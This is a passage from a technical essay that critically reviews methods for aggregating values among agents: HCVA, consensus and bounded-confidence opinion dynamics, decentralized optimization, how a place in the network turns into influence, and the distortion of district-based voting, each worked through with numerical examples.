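Lera-Leri and colleagues also suggested, as future work, letting each person choose their own ethical principle. Trevorrow and Ajmeri pursue a version of this idea in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method, HCVA, collects agents' preferences between utilitarianism and egalitarianism along with their value systems. It derives a single *p* from those preferences and uses it to merge the value systems.

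People are asked about their principles and personal values separately because they can favor a principle even when it works against them. In one of the paper's examples, Charlie is a utilitarian who would like a new metro station near his house. If the city builds stations only in the most populated areas, far from Charlie, the decision follows his principle but goes against his personal values.

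When people are asked about principles, their answers also have to be combined, which itself requires a value of *p*. HCVA therefore merges the answers repeatedly, starting at *p* = 1 and raising *p* by 0.1 each time until the result changes by less than 0.005. It then averages the results and selects the one closest to the average. Trevorrow and Ajmeri acknowledge that this doesn't remove all bias, since the stopping rule affects how much weight low values of *p* get.

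Even if every agent had the same strongly egalitarian preference, the selection step wouldn't seem to favor an egalitarian setting, because merging the answers would return that preference at every *p*. The paper says the merged preference can be mapped to a principle, but it doesn't give a rule that would prevent this problem.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri tested HCVA on the 2016 European Social Survey, with each country as one agent. The values were traditionalism and hedonism, and the decision was whether to support an EU-wide social benefit scheme. To measure preferences about principles, they used a survey question on whether a fair society should have small differences in living standards, counting agreement as egalitarian and disagreement as utilitarian. They concede that the question wasn't designed for this purpose. It is about how a society should distribute wealth, not how a program should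 merge opinions, and someone could want small differences in wealth for utilitarian reasons.

The study compared five ways of merging the countries' value systems, including an earlier method that uses several values of *p* at once. Software then calculated which result was closest to each country's own value system and counted that as the country's vote. A second count gave the results points based on each country's full ranking of all five.

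| Method | *p* | First-choice votes | Points from full rankings | Median distance from a country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 4 | 27 | 0.318 |
| Egalitarian | 10 (standing in for infinity) | 1 | 18 | 0.651 |
| Transition point | 2.2 | 7 | 70 | 0.062 |
| Several values of *p* at once | None | 1 | 39 | 0.076 |
| HCVA | 2.5 | 10 | 76 | 0.114 |

HCVA won both counts, but only narrowly on points. Its result was also further from the median country than the transition point's result, which can be found without information about anyone's principles. The choice of method made almost no practical difference here, because all five methods put support for the benefit scheme between −0.02 and 0 on a scale from −1 to 1.

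Trevorrow and Ajmeri also ran the comparison with eight sets of invented preferences about principles, and the transition point did best in seven. HCVA did best only when the agents' principles strongly supported their personal values. When principles and values didn't match, asking agents about their principles produced results further from their values.

That doesn't necessarily count against the method. These tests measured only how close a result was to the agents' values, and Charlie might accept a result that is worse for him if he thinks the city reached it in the right way. Trevorrow and Ajmeri say that HCVA does best on every measure that includes preferences about principles, but this is unsurprising because HCVA is designed to follow those preferences. A better test would ask people whether they accept the outcome.

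The method also relies on honest answers. An agent in a small minority could claim to be egalitarian to pull the result toward its own values. Trevorrow and Ajmeri set this problem aside by assuming that respondents answer as if they didn't know their own position in society. If agents do answer honestly, the organizer no longer chooses *p* under HCVA, but still chooses which principles to offer and how to turn answers about them into a number. HCVA also doesn't ask agents about the weights. In the main test every country counted once, whatever its population, and in the European Values Study that choice alone changed which value came first.

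## How can agents reach agreements without a central aggregator?

All the central methods, including HCVA, need one program that receives everybody's value system. Agents that exchange messages only with their neighbors need another way to reach a shared result, and the simplest is to repeatedly average their own positions with the ones they receive. The other two parts of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' method, the pull toward original values and the confidence bound, also appear in older models, where the effect of each is easier to see.

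### Averaging with neighbors

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot described how experts could merge their estimates by repeated averaging. In each round, agent *i* replaces its number with a weighted average of the current numbers:

*xᵢ(t + 1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)*

The weight *aᵢⱼ* is how much agent *i* relies on agent *j*, and it is 0 if *i* receives nothing from *j*. Each agent's weights add up to 1. The table of all these weights is the mixing matrix.

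Agents can reach consensus without each hearing from every other agent, because information also travels through intermediaries. Hegselmann and Krause (2002) review the conditions for consensus in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*. With fixed weights, a group always reaches consensus if, after enough rounds, any two agents draw on some common third agent. If the group consists of two subgroups that ignore each other, each subgroup reaches its own consensus.

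The weights also determine what the agents agree on. Suppose one agent starts at 1 and another at 7. If each gives the other half its weight, they meet at 4. If the agent at 7 instead gives the other only a quarter, they meet at 5, because the agent at 7 now has twice the influence of the other. The agents reach the plain average only if the weights each agent receives, including from itself, add up to 1, as the weights it gives do.

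Averaging of this kind nearly always ends in consensus, which real groups often don't reach. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed the model so that each agent can permanently give some weight to its initial opinion. In one of their examples, four agents start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and end at 60, 60, 75 and 75. Under this rule, the agents can reach full consensus only if all those that keep weight on their initial opinions started with the same one.

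### Dropping neighbors who are too far away

Bounded confidence can also produce lasting disagreement. In the Hegselmann-Krause model, each agent takes an equally weighted average of only the opinions within a confidence bound of its own. Because opinions shift, the set of agents it includes can change every round.

If four agents are at 1, 3, 5 and 7 and the bound is 2.5, the agent at 1 can hear the agent at 3 but not the one at 5.

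| Round | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.33 | 4.67 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Agents A and D start six units apart, far outside the bound, but still reach the same opinion because B and C connect them. Hegselmann and Krause report that two, three or four agents always reach consensus if no gap between adjacent opinions exceeds the bound.

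With more agents, an unbroken chain no longer guarantees agreement. Suppose six agents start at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with a bound of exactly 1. The chain stays unbroken for four rounds. In the fifth, the two middle agents each move toward the cluster on their own side, and the gap between them grows to 1.21, which breaks the chain. Three agents finish at 1.67 and three at 3.33.

Hegselmann and Krause found the same pattern in simulations with 625 random opinions between 0 and 1. In three runs from the same starting opinions, a bound of 0.01 left 38 different opinions, a bound of 0.15 left two camps, and a bound of 0.25 led to consensus. Camps form because agents at the extremes have neighbors on only one side, so they move inward and bunch together. These bunches attract opinions from sparser areas nearby until a gap wider than the bound opens, and in this model such a gap never closes.

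In the two-camp run, opinions were spread evenly at the start, and the bound and the averaging created the camps. So when a bounded-confidence method sorts people into groups, this doesn't by itself show that the population contained distinct groups beforehand.

### Giving each agent something to aim for

Plain averaging treats every opinion as equally firm. Decentralized gradient descent, the algorithm behind the 2026 method, lets each agent also act on how much it minds moving. Nedić and Ozdaglar (2009), in *Distributed subgradient methods for multi-agent optimization*, set out a version in which every agent has a private cost function *fᵢ*, and the agents together look for the point with the lowest total cost. Each agent's update combines averaging with a small step that lowers its own cost:

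*xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ(t) − α∇fᵢ(xᵢ(t))*

The gradient *∇fᵢ* points in the direction in which the agent's cost rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the agent the other way. The step size *α* sets how far it moves.

A typical application is choosing a meeting place for a group of robots. Each robot has a function that gives the energy it would need to reach any given place, and the goal is to find the place that requires the least energy in total. The robots can find it by exchanging proposed meeting places with nearby robots, without sending anyone their full functions. This is easier than reaching agreement among people with conflicting values, because the robots' designers have already decided to minimize total energy.

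Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat (2017), in *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization*, compare three ways of connecting the agents. In a hub network, one node collects all the gradients, averages them and sends out the new position. This is simple, but the hub is a single point of failure and can become a bottleneck as the number of agents grows. In a fully connected network, all agents send their gradients to all others, so every agent does the hub's work, and the number of messages grows with the square of the number of agents. They conclude that this arrangement has the same drawbacks as the hub. The work is spread out only in a network where each agent communicates with a few neighbors, but there each agent sees only part of the overall objective, so its steps are approximations.

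In the experiments of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues, the network was fully connected wherever the confidence bounds allowed it, so each agent did what a central aggregator would do.

Approximate steps still lead to the right answer under certain conditions. In *Distributed Subgradient Methods and Quantization Effects*, Nedić, Olshevsky and colleagues (2008) require that the weights each agent gives add up to 1, and so do the weights it receives. Otherwise, some agents' costs would count more than others' in the long run, as with the two agents who met at 5. They also require that the links from some fixed number of rounds, taken together, connect all the agents, though the links in any single round need not.

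### The utility functions and the friends' safety scores

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues give each agent a utility function, which is a cost function with the sign reversed. For a proposed decision matrix, it is

*uᵢ(X) = −Σⱼ Σₖ ((xₖⱼ − xᵢ,ₖⱼ) / (1 − ωᵢ,ⱼ))²*

Here *xₖⱼ* is the proposed score of option *k* under value *j*, *xᵢ,ₖⱼ* is the score the person originally gave, and *ωᵢ,ⱼ* is the person's weight for that value. Utility is 0 when the proposal matches the person's own matrix and falls with the square of the distance between them. A second function of the same form applies to weight vectors.

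Dividing by 1 − *ω* makes people more sensitive about the values they care about most. The sensitivity is 1/(1 − *ω*)². In a group that reaches one agreement, each shared score is the average of the members' scores, weighted by these sensitivities. The four friends compare as follows on the safety of the private car.

| Friend | Safety score | Weight on safety | Sensitivity | Share of influence |
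|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.2 | 1.56 | 12.4% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 6.25 | 49.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 2.04 | 16.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.78 | 22.0% |

The shared score is 3.05, compared with a plain average of 3.5. Friend 2 has almost half the influence because he cares most about safety. This seems reasonable for someone who values safety above everything else, but influence rises faster than the weight placed on safety. Friend 2 puts three times as much weight on safety as Friend 1 and has four times the influence. A person who put 0.9 on safety would have a sensitivity of 100, 64 times Friend 1's.

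The same calculation for the rest of the value system gives shared weights of about 0.34 for power, 0.24 for tradition and 0.42 for safety. Car sharing then gets a weighted total of 4.5 and the private car 3.4, so the friends would share a car.

### The update rule

The agents find these numbers by repeating one update:

*Xᵢ(t + 1) = P[Xᵢ(t) + ε Σⱼ (Xⱼ(t) − Xᵢ(t)) + α(t)∇uᵢ(Xᵢ(t))]*

The sum over the agent's current neighbors moves the agent's scores a fraction *ε* of the way toward each neighbor's. The last term pulls them back toward its person's original scores. *P* replaces any number outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted one, so scores stay between 1 and 7 in the friends' case. Weight vectors follow the same update, with *P* keeping the weights positive and their sum at 1.

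All agents use the same *ε*, which must be smaller than 1 divided by the largest number of neighbors any agent has. No agent can determine that number from its own connections alone. A designer can instead base *ε* on the total number of agents, but someone still has to choose *ε* and the schedule for the step size *α* for everyone.

The table shows how the safety score changes when all four friends are linked to each other, *ε* is 0.1, and the step size in the second update is 0.05.

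| | Friend 1 | Friend 2 | Friend 3 | Friend 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| After one update | 5.60 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 2.00 |
| After two updates | 4.98 | 3.20 | 3.28 | 2.32 |
| End result if the step size stays at 0.05 | 4.26 | 3.07 | 3.12 | 2.29 |
| End result if the step size shrinks toward 0 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 3.05 |

The first update only averages the friends' scores, because nothing pulls a score back until it has moved from its original value. From the second update on, averaging brings the scores closer together while the pull draws each one back toward its original value. With a constant step size, the two effects balance, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, and the friends never agree.

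Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues therefore let the step size shrink toward zero. Averaging then dominates, and all agents that remain connected converge on exactly the same value system. Their original values influence which value system they reach but can't prevent them from agreeing. The designer sets the schedule on which an agent's resistance to its neighbors fades, regardless of what the person it represents would want. That person can resist agreement only through the confidence bounds.

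### How links form and break

Every agent has two confidence bounds, one for decision matrices and one for weight vectors. Two agents are linked only if the distance between their current matrices is less than the smaller of their matrix bounds, and the same holds for their weight vectors. After each update, agents drop neighbors that have moved out of range and add any newly discovered agents within range.

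The method measures the distance between two matrices by squaring the difference in each entry, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Friends 3 and 4 are 4.7 apart, Friends 2 and 3 are 6.6 apart, and Friends 1 and 4 are 14.7 apart. If all four had a matrix bound of 5 and generous weight bounds, only Friends 3 and 4 would be linked. They would reach an agreement, and Friends 1 and 2 would each stay alone.

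Once the links stop changing, each connected part of the network is a final group. Two agents can belong to the same group without a direct link, as long as a chain of links joins them. All the agents reach a single agreement only if the whole network is connected.

The rule lets agents keep discovering new neighbors, and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues write that this keeps people from being segregated permanently. But two agents can form a new link only if they come within range of each other, and after a split each group moves toward its own members' values. In the one-dimensional model of Hegselmann and Krause, groups that have split never meet again. In the 2026 method, the pull toward original values might sometimes bring groups back together, though nothing in the method makes this likely.

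### When the process converges

Convergence requires conditions on the utility functions, the step sizes and the network. The gradients of the utility functions must stay below some limit, which they do here because scores and weights have fixed ranges. The step sizes must add up to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum. Step sizes that shrink as 1/*t* meet both conditions. If they shrank as 1/*t*², the gradients could move the friends only a limited total distance, and the friends could stop somewhere between 3.5, the result of averaging alone, and 3.05.

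A two-agent example from Hegselmann and Krause shows the same effect. One agent never moves, and the other gives it less weight over time. The second agent eventually reaches the first if that weight shrinks as 1/*t*, but gets only halfway if it shrinks as 1/*t*².

The conditions on the network are harder to guarantee. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues rely on a proof from *Constrained Consensus and Optimization in Multi-Agent Networks* (Nedić, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2008), which covers networks that change over time, provided that the agents stay connected often enough. In that setting, the links change independently of the agents' positions, whereas in the 2026 method the links and positions determine each other.

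Lobel, Ozdaglar and Feijer (2010), in *Distributed Multi-Agent Optimization with State-Dependent Communication*, studied what happens when agents are less likely to communicate the further apart their positions are. They found cases in which the positions drift apart without limit for any constant step size, which doesn't happen when the links are independent of the positions. They proved that the agents converge to the best shared solution if the step size shrinks suitably. But they assumed a fixed set of links along which agents always have some chance of communicating, however far apart their positions are. A confidence bound violates this assumption because it prevents two agents from communicating while their positions are too far apart.

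The guarantee for the 2026 method depends on Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' assumption that each final group stays sufficiently connected. If it does, its members converge to the value system that maximizes the sum of their utilities. Hegselmann and Krause proved that groups always settle in a finite number of rounds, but in their model nothing pulls agents back toward their starting points. I don't think relying on the connectedness assumption matters much for the two case studies, where the groups evidently did settle, but it matters more for anyone who wants to promise in advance that the process will end.

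### What the method found in the two data sets

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tried four confidence bounds on the Dutch energy data and the European survey data: the first quartile, median, third quartile and maximum of all the pairwise distances. In each run, every agent had the same bound. With the median, for instance, half of all pairs start out close enough on that measure to link.

| Confidence bound | Dutch residents: groups | Average distance within groups: matrices, weights | European countries: groups | Average distance within groups: matrices, weights |
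|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 0.29, 0.02 | 11 | 0.10, 0.02 |
| Median | 8 | 0.84, 0.08 | 2 | 0.52, 0.16 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1.86, 0.12 | 1 | 0.84, 0.33 |
| Maximum | 1 | 2.47, 0.25 | Not run | Not run |

Since the Dutch matrices contain only zeros and ones, a distance of 2.47 corresponds to about six differing entries out of 30. Tighter bounds produce more groups with more similar members. But of the 45 groups, one is large and many consist of a single person.

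The researchers prefer the eight groups at the median, which give nearly the same range of utilities as the 45. They ranked the six energy policies for each group with TOPSIS, a standard method that orders options by their closeness to an ideal one. Becoming the Netherlands' sustainable energy supplier was unpopular among residents overall, but it ranks first in two groups and last in another. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the eight groups, so the two that rank it first could contain very few people.

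The decentralized method did better on utility than the central method of Lera-Leri and colleagues. In the Dutch data, the central method's utilitarian setting produced the widest range of utilities, including some very low ones. Its egalitarian setting kept everyone's utility for the decision matrix between −12.33 and −8, but most residents did better under the decentralized method. Tighter bounds helped most with the weight vectors, where the two tightest bounds left fewer people with low utilities. In the European data, having just two agreements instead of the central method's one considerably narrowed the range of utilities.

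At the median bound, Europe splits into two blocs. The mainly Eastern bloc, which also includes Italy and Portugal, leans toward religiosity, while the mainly Western bloc leans toward permissiveness. The paper reports these shared scores on a scale from −1 to 1.

| | Lower-scoring bloc | Higher-scoring bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex parenthood, religious respondents | −0.62 | 0.11 |
| Same-sex parenthood, non-religious respondents | −0.38 | 0.32 |
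| Divorce, religious respondents | −0.37 | 0.23 |
| Divorce, non-religious respondents | 0.15 | 0.54 |

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the religious bloc. The labels are probably swapped, since this reverses the pattern in the country data, where religious respondents rate divorce far lower in Georgia than in Denmark. The blocs also differ in more than how religious their countries are, because non-religious respondents in the lower-scoring bloc rate both items lower than religious respondents in the other bloc do.

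### Does every member find the agreement acceptable?

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues define the problem as finding groups whose shared value system is acceptable to every member. A value system is acceptable to a member if it falls within that member's confidence bounds, measured from the member's original value system. But the link rule uses the distance between two agents' current positions, so an agent can move far from its original values as long as its neighbors move with it.

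The chain of agents at 1, 3, 5 and 7 shows how this can move agents further than their bounds should allow. If they all have a bound of 2.5 and equal sensitivities, and follow the 2026 update with small steps, the gaps between neighbors shrink, no link breaks, and all four end at 4. Agents A and D have then moved three units from their starting points, although neither was supposed to accept more than 2.5.

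No single agreement could satisfy all four, because A accepts nothing above 3.5 and D accepts nothing below 4.5. Two agreements could satisfy everyone if, for example, A and B settled at 2 and C and D settled at 6, each one unit from their original position. The method returns one group, although its own definition of the problem requires at least two.

With longer chains, agents can move further from where they started. When Hegselmann and Krause's 625 agents reached consensus near the middle of the scale with a bound of 0.25, those who started at the ends had moved by about 0.5, twice the bound. In the European data, the third-quartile bound put every country in one group, even though about a quarter of the pairs had started further apart than the bound. Every country may still have ended up within its own bounds, since an agreement can lie between two distant countries and be acceptable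 to both. The paper reports how similar group members are to each other, but not how many ended up within their own bounds.

The algorithm in *Constrained Consensus*, by Nedić and colleagues, is one possible fix. Each agent has a private set of acceptable positions and moves to the nearest point in that set after every round of averaging. If the sets have a point in common, the agents agree on one that all of them accept; otherwise, they never reach consensus. In the chain, A would stop at 3.5 and D at 4.5. They would be close enough to keep their link but unable to agree, so the method would also need a rule for dividing such a group.

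Alternatively, each agent could compare the finished agreement with its original values and leave if the distance exceeds its bound. This takes no extra communication, because each agent already knows its own values and bound. But the result would depend on who leaves first. If only A leaves the chain, the other three can settle at 5, which all of them accept. If A and D leave together, B and C stay at 4, and A and D have no agreement with anyone.

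## When do the two approaches give different results?

A central program that maximized the four friends' total utility would give the private car a safety score of 3.05, the same score that the friends' agents reach by exchanging messages. Removing the central program therefore doesn't by itself change the result. When the results do differ, the difference has another cause, which a central program could often reproduce.

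### Why neighbors can match a central program

The friends' first two updates show how the two approaches reach matching results. The first update changed every friend's score but left the average at 3.5, because each link raised one friend's score by as much as it lowered the other's. In the second update, the pulls toward the original scores took effect and the average fell to 3.44. The drop equals the sum of the four pulls, multiplied by the step size and divided by four. A central program adjusting one shared score to maximize total utility would take almost the same step. The only difference is that each agent calculates its pull at its own current score instead of a shared one, and this difference disappears as the scores converge.

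Each row of the mixing matrix lists the weights that one agent gives, and each column lists the weights that one agent receives. Every row sums to 1, but gains and losses cancel only if every column does too. Nedić and colleagues proved in *Constrained Consensus* that, in that case, all agents end at the same best point for the whole group. Besides the conditions on connectivity and step size, the proof assumes that every agent has a convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) cost function and the same range of permitted positions.

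The guarantee covers fewer networks when agents have private limits on what they accept. For such agents, Nedić and colleagues proved convergence to the best shared point only in networks where every agent hears from every other and weights all of them equally. Adding such limits to the 2026 method to keep members within their own confidence bounds would therefore weaken its guarantee in sparser networks.

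The method of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues meets the condition on columns because linked agents always give each other the same weight. An agent with many neighbors receives more weight from others but also gives more away. Once a group has settled, it reaches the same agreement that a central program would compute from the members' value systems. A central program could also reproduce the groups by storing everyone's values and running the same updates.

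### Where the utility gains came from

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues reported that their decentralized method gave most people higher utility than the central method of Lera-Leri and colleagues. This may be because the two methods optimize different things and allow different numbers of agreements. The absence of a center can't explain the result, since a center could have produced the same agreements.

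The objective matters because the researchers scored every method with their own utility functions, which the decentralized method maximizes and the central one doesn't. Whatever the data, the single agreement that maximizes total utility gets the highest total of any single agreement. A different measure can reverse the order. If the friends add up plain distances instead, the median safety score of 3 beats 3.05, with a total distance of 6 against 6.11.

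The comparison also tested the central method only at its two extreme settings, *p* = 1 and *p* = infinity. On the Dutch decision matrices, *p* = 1 produces only zeros and *p* = infinity produces only 0.5s. The setting *p* = 2 would have been a closer match to the 2026 utility functions, which also use squared distances.

The friends' safety scores for the private car show how much each difference can contribute. The table lists total utility under the 2026 function, where 0 is the best possible total. In the last two rows, Friend 1 has a separate agreement and the other three share one.

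| Rule | Shared score | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| One agreement, median (*p* = 1) | 3 | −36.11 |
| One agreement, mean (*p* = 2) | 3.5 | −38.57 |
| One agreement, midpoint (*p* = infinity) | 4 | −47.35 |
| One agreement, highest total utility | 3.05 | −36.07 |
| Two agreements, medians | 7 and 3 | −11.11 |
| Two agreements, highest total utility | 7 and 2.50 | −8.32 |

Changing the objective barely improves on the median here, but clearly improves on the midpoint. Allowing a second agreement removes more than two thirds of the loss, even when a central program uses plain medians.

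Utility is nearly always higher with more agreements. When a group splits, both parts could keep the old agreement, so the best achievable total can't fall. If each of the 876 Dutch residents had a separate agreement, everyone would have a utility of 0, the maximum. A municipality therefore can't use utility to decide how many agreements are worth having.

The published results partly separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the number of agreements, because the widest confidence bound produced a single agreement for the Dutch residents. For the decision matrices, the range of utilities was similar at all four bounds, including the widest, and narrower than under the central method's utilitarian setting, which suggests that the objective narrowed it. For the weight vectors, the range became much narrower only at the two tightest bounds, which suggests that the number of agreements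 was responsible.

The missing comparison is with a central clustering program that uses the same utility functions and forms the same number of groups, eight for the Dutch data and two for the European data. It would compute the best agreement for each group, move every person to the group whose agreement gives them the highest utility, and repeat until nobody moves. Neither step can lower total utility, so if the program started from the eight groups the decentralized method found, its final total would be at least as high.

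A fair test would also count how many people end up with an agreement within their own confidence bounds. The decentralized method might do better on this measure because it uses the bounds to form groups, while ordinary clustering ignores them. But a central program could use the bounds too, so a better result would be evidence for using the bounds, not for decentralizing.

### How a place in the network becomes voting weight

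The match with a central program breaks down when agents' influence depends on their position in the network. Suppose Friends 2, 3 and 4 can exchange messages only with Friend 1, so that the network is a star with Friend 1 at the hub. Everyone repeatedly takes the plain average of their own score and the scores they receive. The rule sounds fair because everybody follows it and nobody favors anyone, but it produces this mixing matrix:

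| Weight given by | To Friend 1 | To Friend 2 | To Friend 3 | To Friend 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Friend 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Friend 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Friend 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total received | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Each row sums to 1, but the columns don't. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain how to find the influence that each starting opinion has on the final consensus. An agent's influence *sⱼ* satisfies

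*sⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢaᵢⱼ*

where *aᵢⱼ* is the weight that agent *i* gives to agent *j*. In words, agents get their influence from those who listen to them, in proportion to how influential the listeners are and how closely they listen. When all links run both ways and everyone averages equally, the solution is simple. Influence is proportional to the number of opinions an agent averages, counting its own.

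Friend 1 averages four opinions and the others average two each, so Friend 1 has 40% of the influence and the others have 20% each. The shared safety score for the private car is 0.4 × 7 + 0.2 × (3 + 3 + 1) = 4.2, compared with a plain average of 3.5. If Friend 4 were at the hub instead, the shared score would be 3.0.

This is enough to change the decision. If the friends merge all their scores and weights through the star with Friend 1 at the hub, the private car gets a weighted total of 4.2 and car sharing gets 3.6. They would then take the private car, although three of the four prefer car sharing. Plain averaging gives the private car 3.5 and car sharing 4.3, so they would choose car sharing.

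The imbalance between the hub and the other agents grows with the size of the star. If the 876 Dutch agents formed a star and averaged in this way, the hub would have a third of all the influence and each other agent less than a tenth of a percent, so the resident at the hub would count as much as 438 others combined.

*Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) points out that a single link from a highly influential agent can be enough to make another agent influential, so counting links doesn't always show who has influence. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, agent 1 divides its attention equally between agents 2 and 3, agent 2 listens only to agent 1, and agent 3 listens only to agent 2. Agents 1 and 2 each end up with 40% of the influence, although agent 2 has two listeners and agent 1 has only one. Agent 3 also has one listener but gets 20%.

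The pull toward original values doesn't remove this effect. In *A Joint Power-Privacy Control Framework for Decentralized Learning* (2026), devices train a model together over uneven wireless connections. When only the rows of the mixing matrix sum to 1, the devices minimize the sum of their losses, weighted by each device's influence. In the star, the friends' sensitivities would then combine with their network positions, and the method would give a safety score of 3.49 instead of 3.05.

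The simplest way to correct the imbalance is to have each pair of linked agents give each other the same weight, as in the 2026 method. With a weight of 0.2 per link, Friend 1 would give his own score a weight of 0.4, the others would give theirs 0.8, and the star would settle at 3.5.

That requires two-way links. *Achieving Linear Speedup and Near-Optimal Complexity for Decentralized Optimization over Row-stochastic Networks* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies networks where some messages travel in only one direction, for instance because some devices have stronger transmitters. An agent in such a network can count the messages it receives but may not know how many others receive its own, so it can easily make its row sum to 1 but usually can't do the same for its column.

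In such networks, agents can estimate their own influence as they communicate and divide by it. In the friends' star, dividing each score by four times that friend's influence turns 7, 3, 3 and 1 into 4.375, 3.75, 3.75 and 1.25, and mixing these numbers gives exactly 3.5. Early estimates of influence can be very small, and dividing by a tiny number makes the process unstable. Liang and colleagues therefore let the agents exchange several rounds of messages between updates.

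Unequal influence can also be intentional. *Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices in Decentralized Learning* (2025) compares two ways of giving some agents more weight. Designers can multiply each agent's cost by its intended weight and keep the mixing balanced, or leave the costs unchanged and choose a mixing matrix that produces the intended influence. Both aim at the same weighted objective. A network of European countries could use either one to give equal weight to each person rather than each country, as the central method did with population weights.

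In the central method, someone has to write down the weights. In a network, Friend 1 can count double without anyone deciding that he should, and the friends may not notice. Anyone who wants to check needs the whole mixing matrix, and perhaps no single agent has it. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest, as future work, giving links different strengths to reflect influence or trust. Two agents often don't trust each other equally, so that extension would need either a correction for unequal influence or a decision about whose extra influence is justified.

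### What gets lost when groups decide first

The two approaches can also give different results when each group chooses its own winner before anyone combines the choices. The United States elects its president roughly this way, and in 2016 Donald Trump won with 46.1% of the popular vote to Hillary Clinton's 48.2%.

*The distortion of distributed voting* (Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris, 2019) measures how much value such a procedure can lose. In its model, every voter divides one unit of value among *m* options, much as the residents of Súdwest-Fryslân divided 100 points among six policies. The voters belong to *k* districts. Each district chooses a winner by some voting rule, and the option that wins the most districts wins overall. Distortion is the total value of the best option divided by the total value of the chosen option, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means the procedure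 always chooses the best option.

Suppose five districts of equal size are choosing among three energy policies. Each resident divides 100 points among the policies, and residents of the same district all agree. Each district picks the policy with the most points, a method known as range voting.

| Policy | Points per resident, districts 1, 2 and 3 | Points per resident, districts 4 and 5 | Average over all five |
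|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 0 | 20.4 |
| B | 33 | 100 | 59.8 |
| C | 33 | 0 | 19.8 |
| District winner | A | B | |

Policy A wins by three districts to two, although residents overall gave B nearly three times as many points. Most of A's districts were almost indifferent between the policies, but reporting only the winner hides this. If the districts reported their point totals instead, anyone could add them up and find that B is best. The information is lost because the districts leave out their totals, not because they do their own counting.

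For districts of equal size, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that distortion under range voting is at most

*1 + mk/2*

The formula comes from their worst case, which needs more options than districts. Every district picks a different winner, and the tie goes to an option that its own district barely preferred. That option has an average value of just over 1/*m* there and zero elsewhere. A rival has an average value of almost 1/*m* in that district, 1 in the district it wins, and almost 1/2 in each of the other *k* − 2. Dividing the rival's total by the overall winner's gives 1 + *mk*/2.

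With three options and five districts, the formula gives an upper bound of 8.5. This bound can't be reached, because five districts can't have five different winners when there are only three options. The actual worst case is 4.75, which occurs when A and B win two districts each, C narrowly beats B in the fifth, and the tie between A and B goes to A.

Distortion can be much higher when people name only their favorite option, as in plurality voting. The limit for equal districts is then

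*1 + 3m²k/4*

or 34.75 for three options and five districts, again as a ceiling. To see how information now gets lost twice, suppose each district has 100 residents. In districts 1 to 3, A gets 34 votes from people who are nearly indifferent, with points of 34, 33 and 33. B gets 33 votes from people who give it all 100 points. C gets 33 votes from people who give it 51 points and B 49. A still wins three districts, but averages about 7 points per resident across all five, while B averages about 76.

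Districts of unequal size raise the limits further if each district still has one vote. For 100 people and three options, the limit under range voting rises from 8.5 with five districts of 20 to 23.5 with one district of 60 and four of 10. Weighting districts by size doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from the paper, seven voters form districts of three, two and two, weighted by size. The three options have total values of 3.9, 1.7 and 1.4, and the option worth 1.4 wins because the largest district slightly prefers it.

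Careful district boundaries can't always prevent this. For any number of equal districts, two or more, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues constructed cases where the best option loses under range voting no matter how the voters are divided. Deciding whether a good division exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in all large cases.

### How large the loss is in practice

Worst-case results are a poor guide to ordinary cases, so Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues also ran simulations using joke ratings from Jester, a public data set. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew 100 people who had rated the same eight jokes and randomly divided them into districts. Under plurality voting, distortion was 3.71% higher with five districts than with none, and 6.44% higher with 25.

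They also tested bad divisions by keeping the worst of 100 random divisions in each run. With five districts of equal weight, average distortion under range voting was then 4.60. This looks too high. *Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris, 2023) used the same jokes and found that choosing one almost at random gave a distortion of only about 1.17, so the best joke was only slightly better than the average one. For distortion to reach 4.60, jokes worth about a quarter of the average would have to keep winning elections.

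The 2023 study found small losses from random districts. With five districts, average distortion was 1.018 under range voting and 1.064 under plurality, compared with 1 and 1.049 without districts. In simulations with invented preferences, average distortion rose most between one district and two, with no clear pattern after that.

These results don't apply directly to groups that form because their members agree. A random district resembles the whole population, so it usually prefers the same option, but the 2026 method deliberately creates groups that differ from one another. Agreement within a group doesn't prevent distortion either. Within each of the five energy districts, everyone had the same preferences, yet the districts still chose A.

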